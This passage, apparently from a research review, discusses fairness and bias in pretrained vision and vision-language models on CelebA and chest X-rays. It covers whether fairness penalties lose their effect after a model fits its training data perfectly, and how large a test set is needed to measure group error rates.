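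Some of the CelebA errors may come from the question itself. The largest LLaVA model was right about wavy hair only 45% of the time, worse than if it had always answered "no". Its standard for wavy hair may differ from the annotators'. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Training data may matter more than model size. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) examines many CLIP models (which match images to captions), including 93 from the OpenCLIP project. It measures how strongly each model associates social groups with pleasant or unpleasant concepts, and finds that pretraining data predicts this bias. This bias differs from unequal error rates, but Tan and colleagues reached a similar view. In their tests, switching to another model family improved fairness much more than choosing a larger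 model.

None of these studies tests whether a fairness penalty loses its effect as a large pretrained model becomes wider. Tan and colleagues applied fairness penalties only to a ResNet-18. They also tested two methods that correct CLIP after pretraining, but at only one model size. On CelebA, these methods narrowed the accuracy gap from 16.0 points to 15.6 and 13.7, and slightly lowered accuracy in the worse-off group. Lotfinia and colleagues tested three sizes of DINOv3, a recent pretrained image network, and found differences in false positive rates with all of them. But they used no fairness penalty and trained only a linear classifier. With at most 1,024 inputs and up to 100,000 training X-rays, that classifier is unlikely to fit its training data perfectly.

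A vision-language model used without further training does not minimize a loss on CelebA's labels, so the argument about vanishing penalties does not apply to it directly. It could apply once a developer fine-tunes the model on a few thousand labeled photographs, which a model of that size could easily memorize. Better pretrained features might leave a smaller gap for the penalty to close, but they would not stop the penalty from vanishing after a perfect fit. Testing this would require a larger test set than CelebA's, because measuring an error rate near 45% to within 2 points takes about 2,400 independent examples from the group, and all of CelebA contains fewer photographs of blond men than that.
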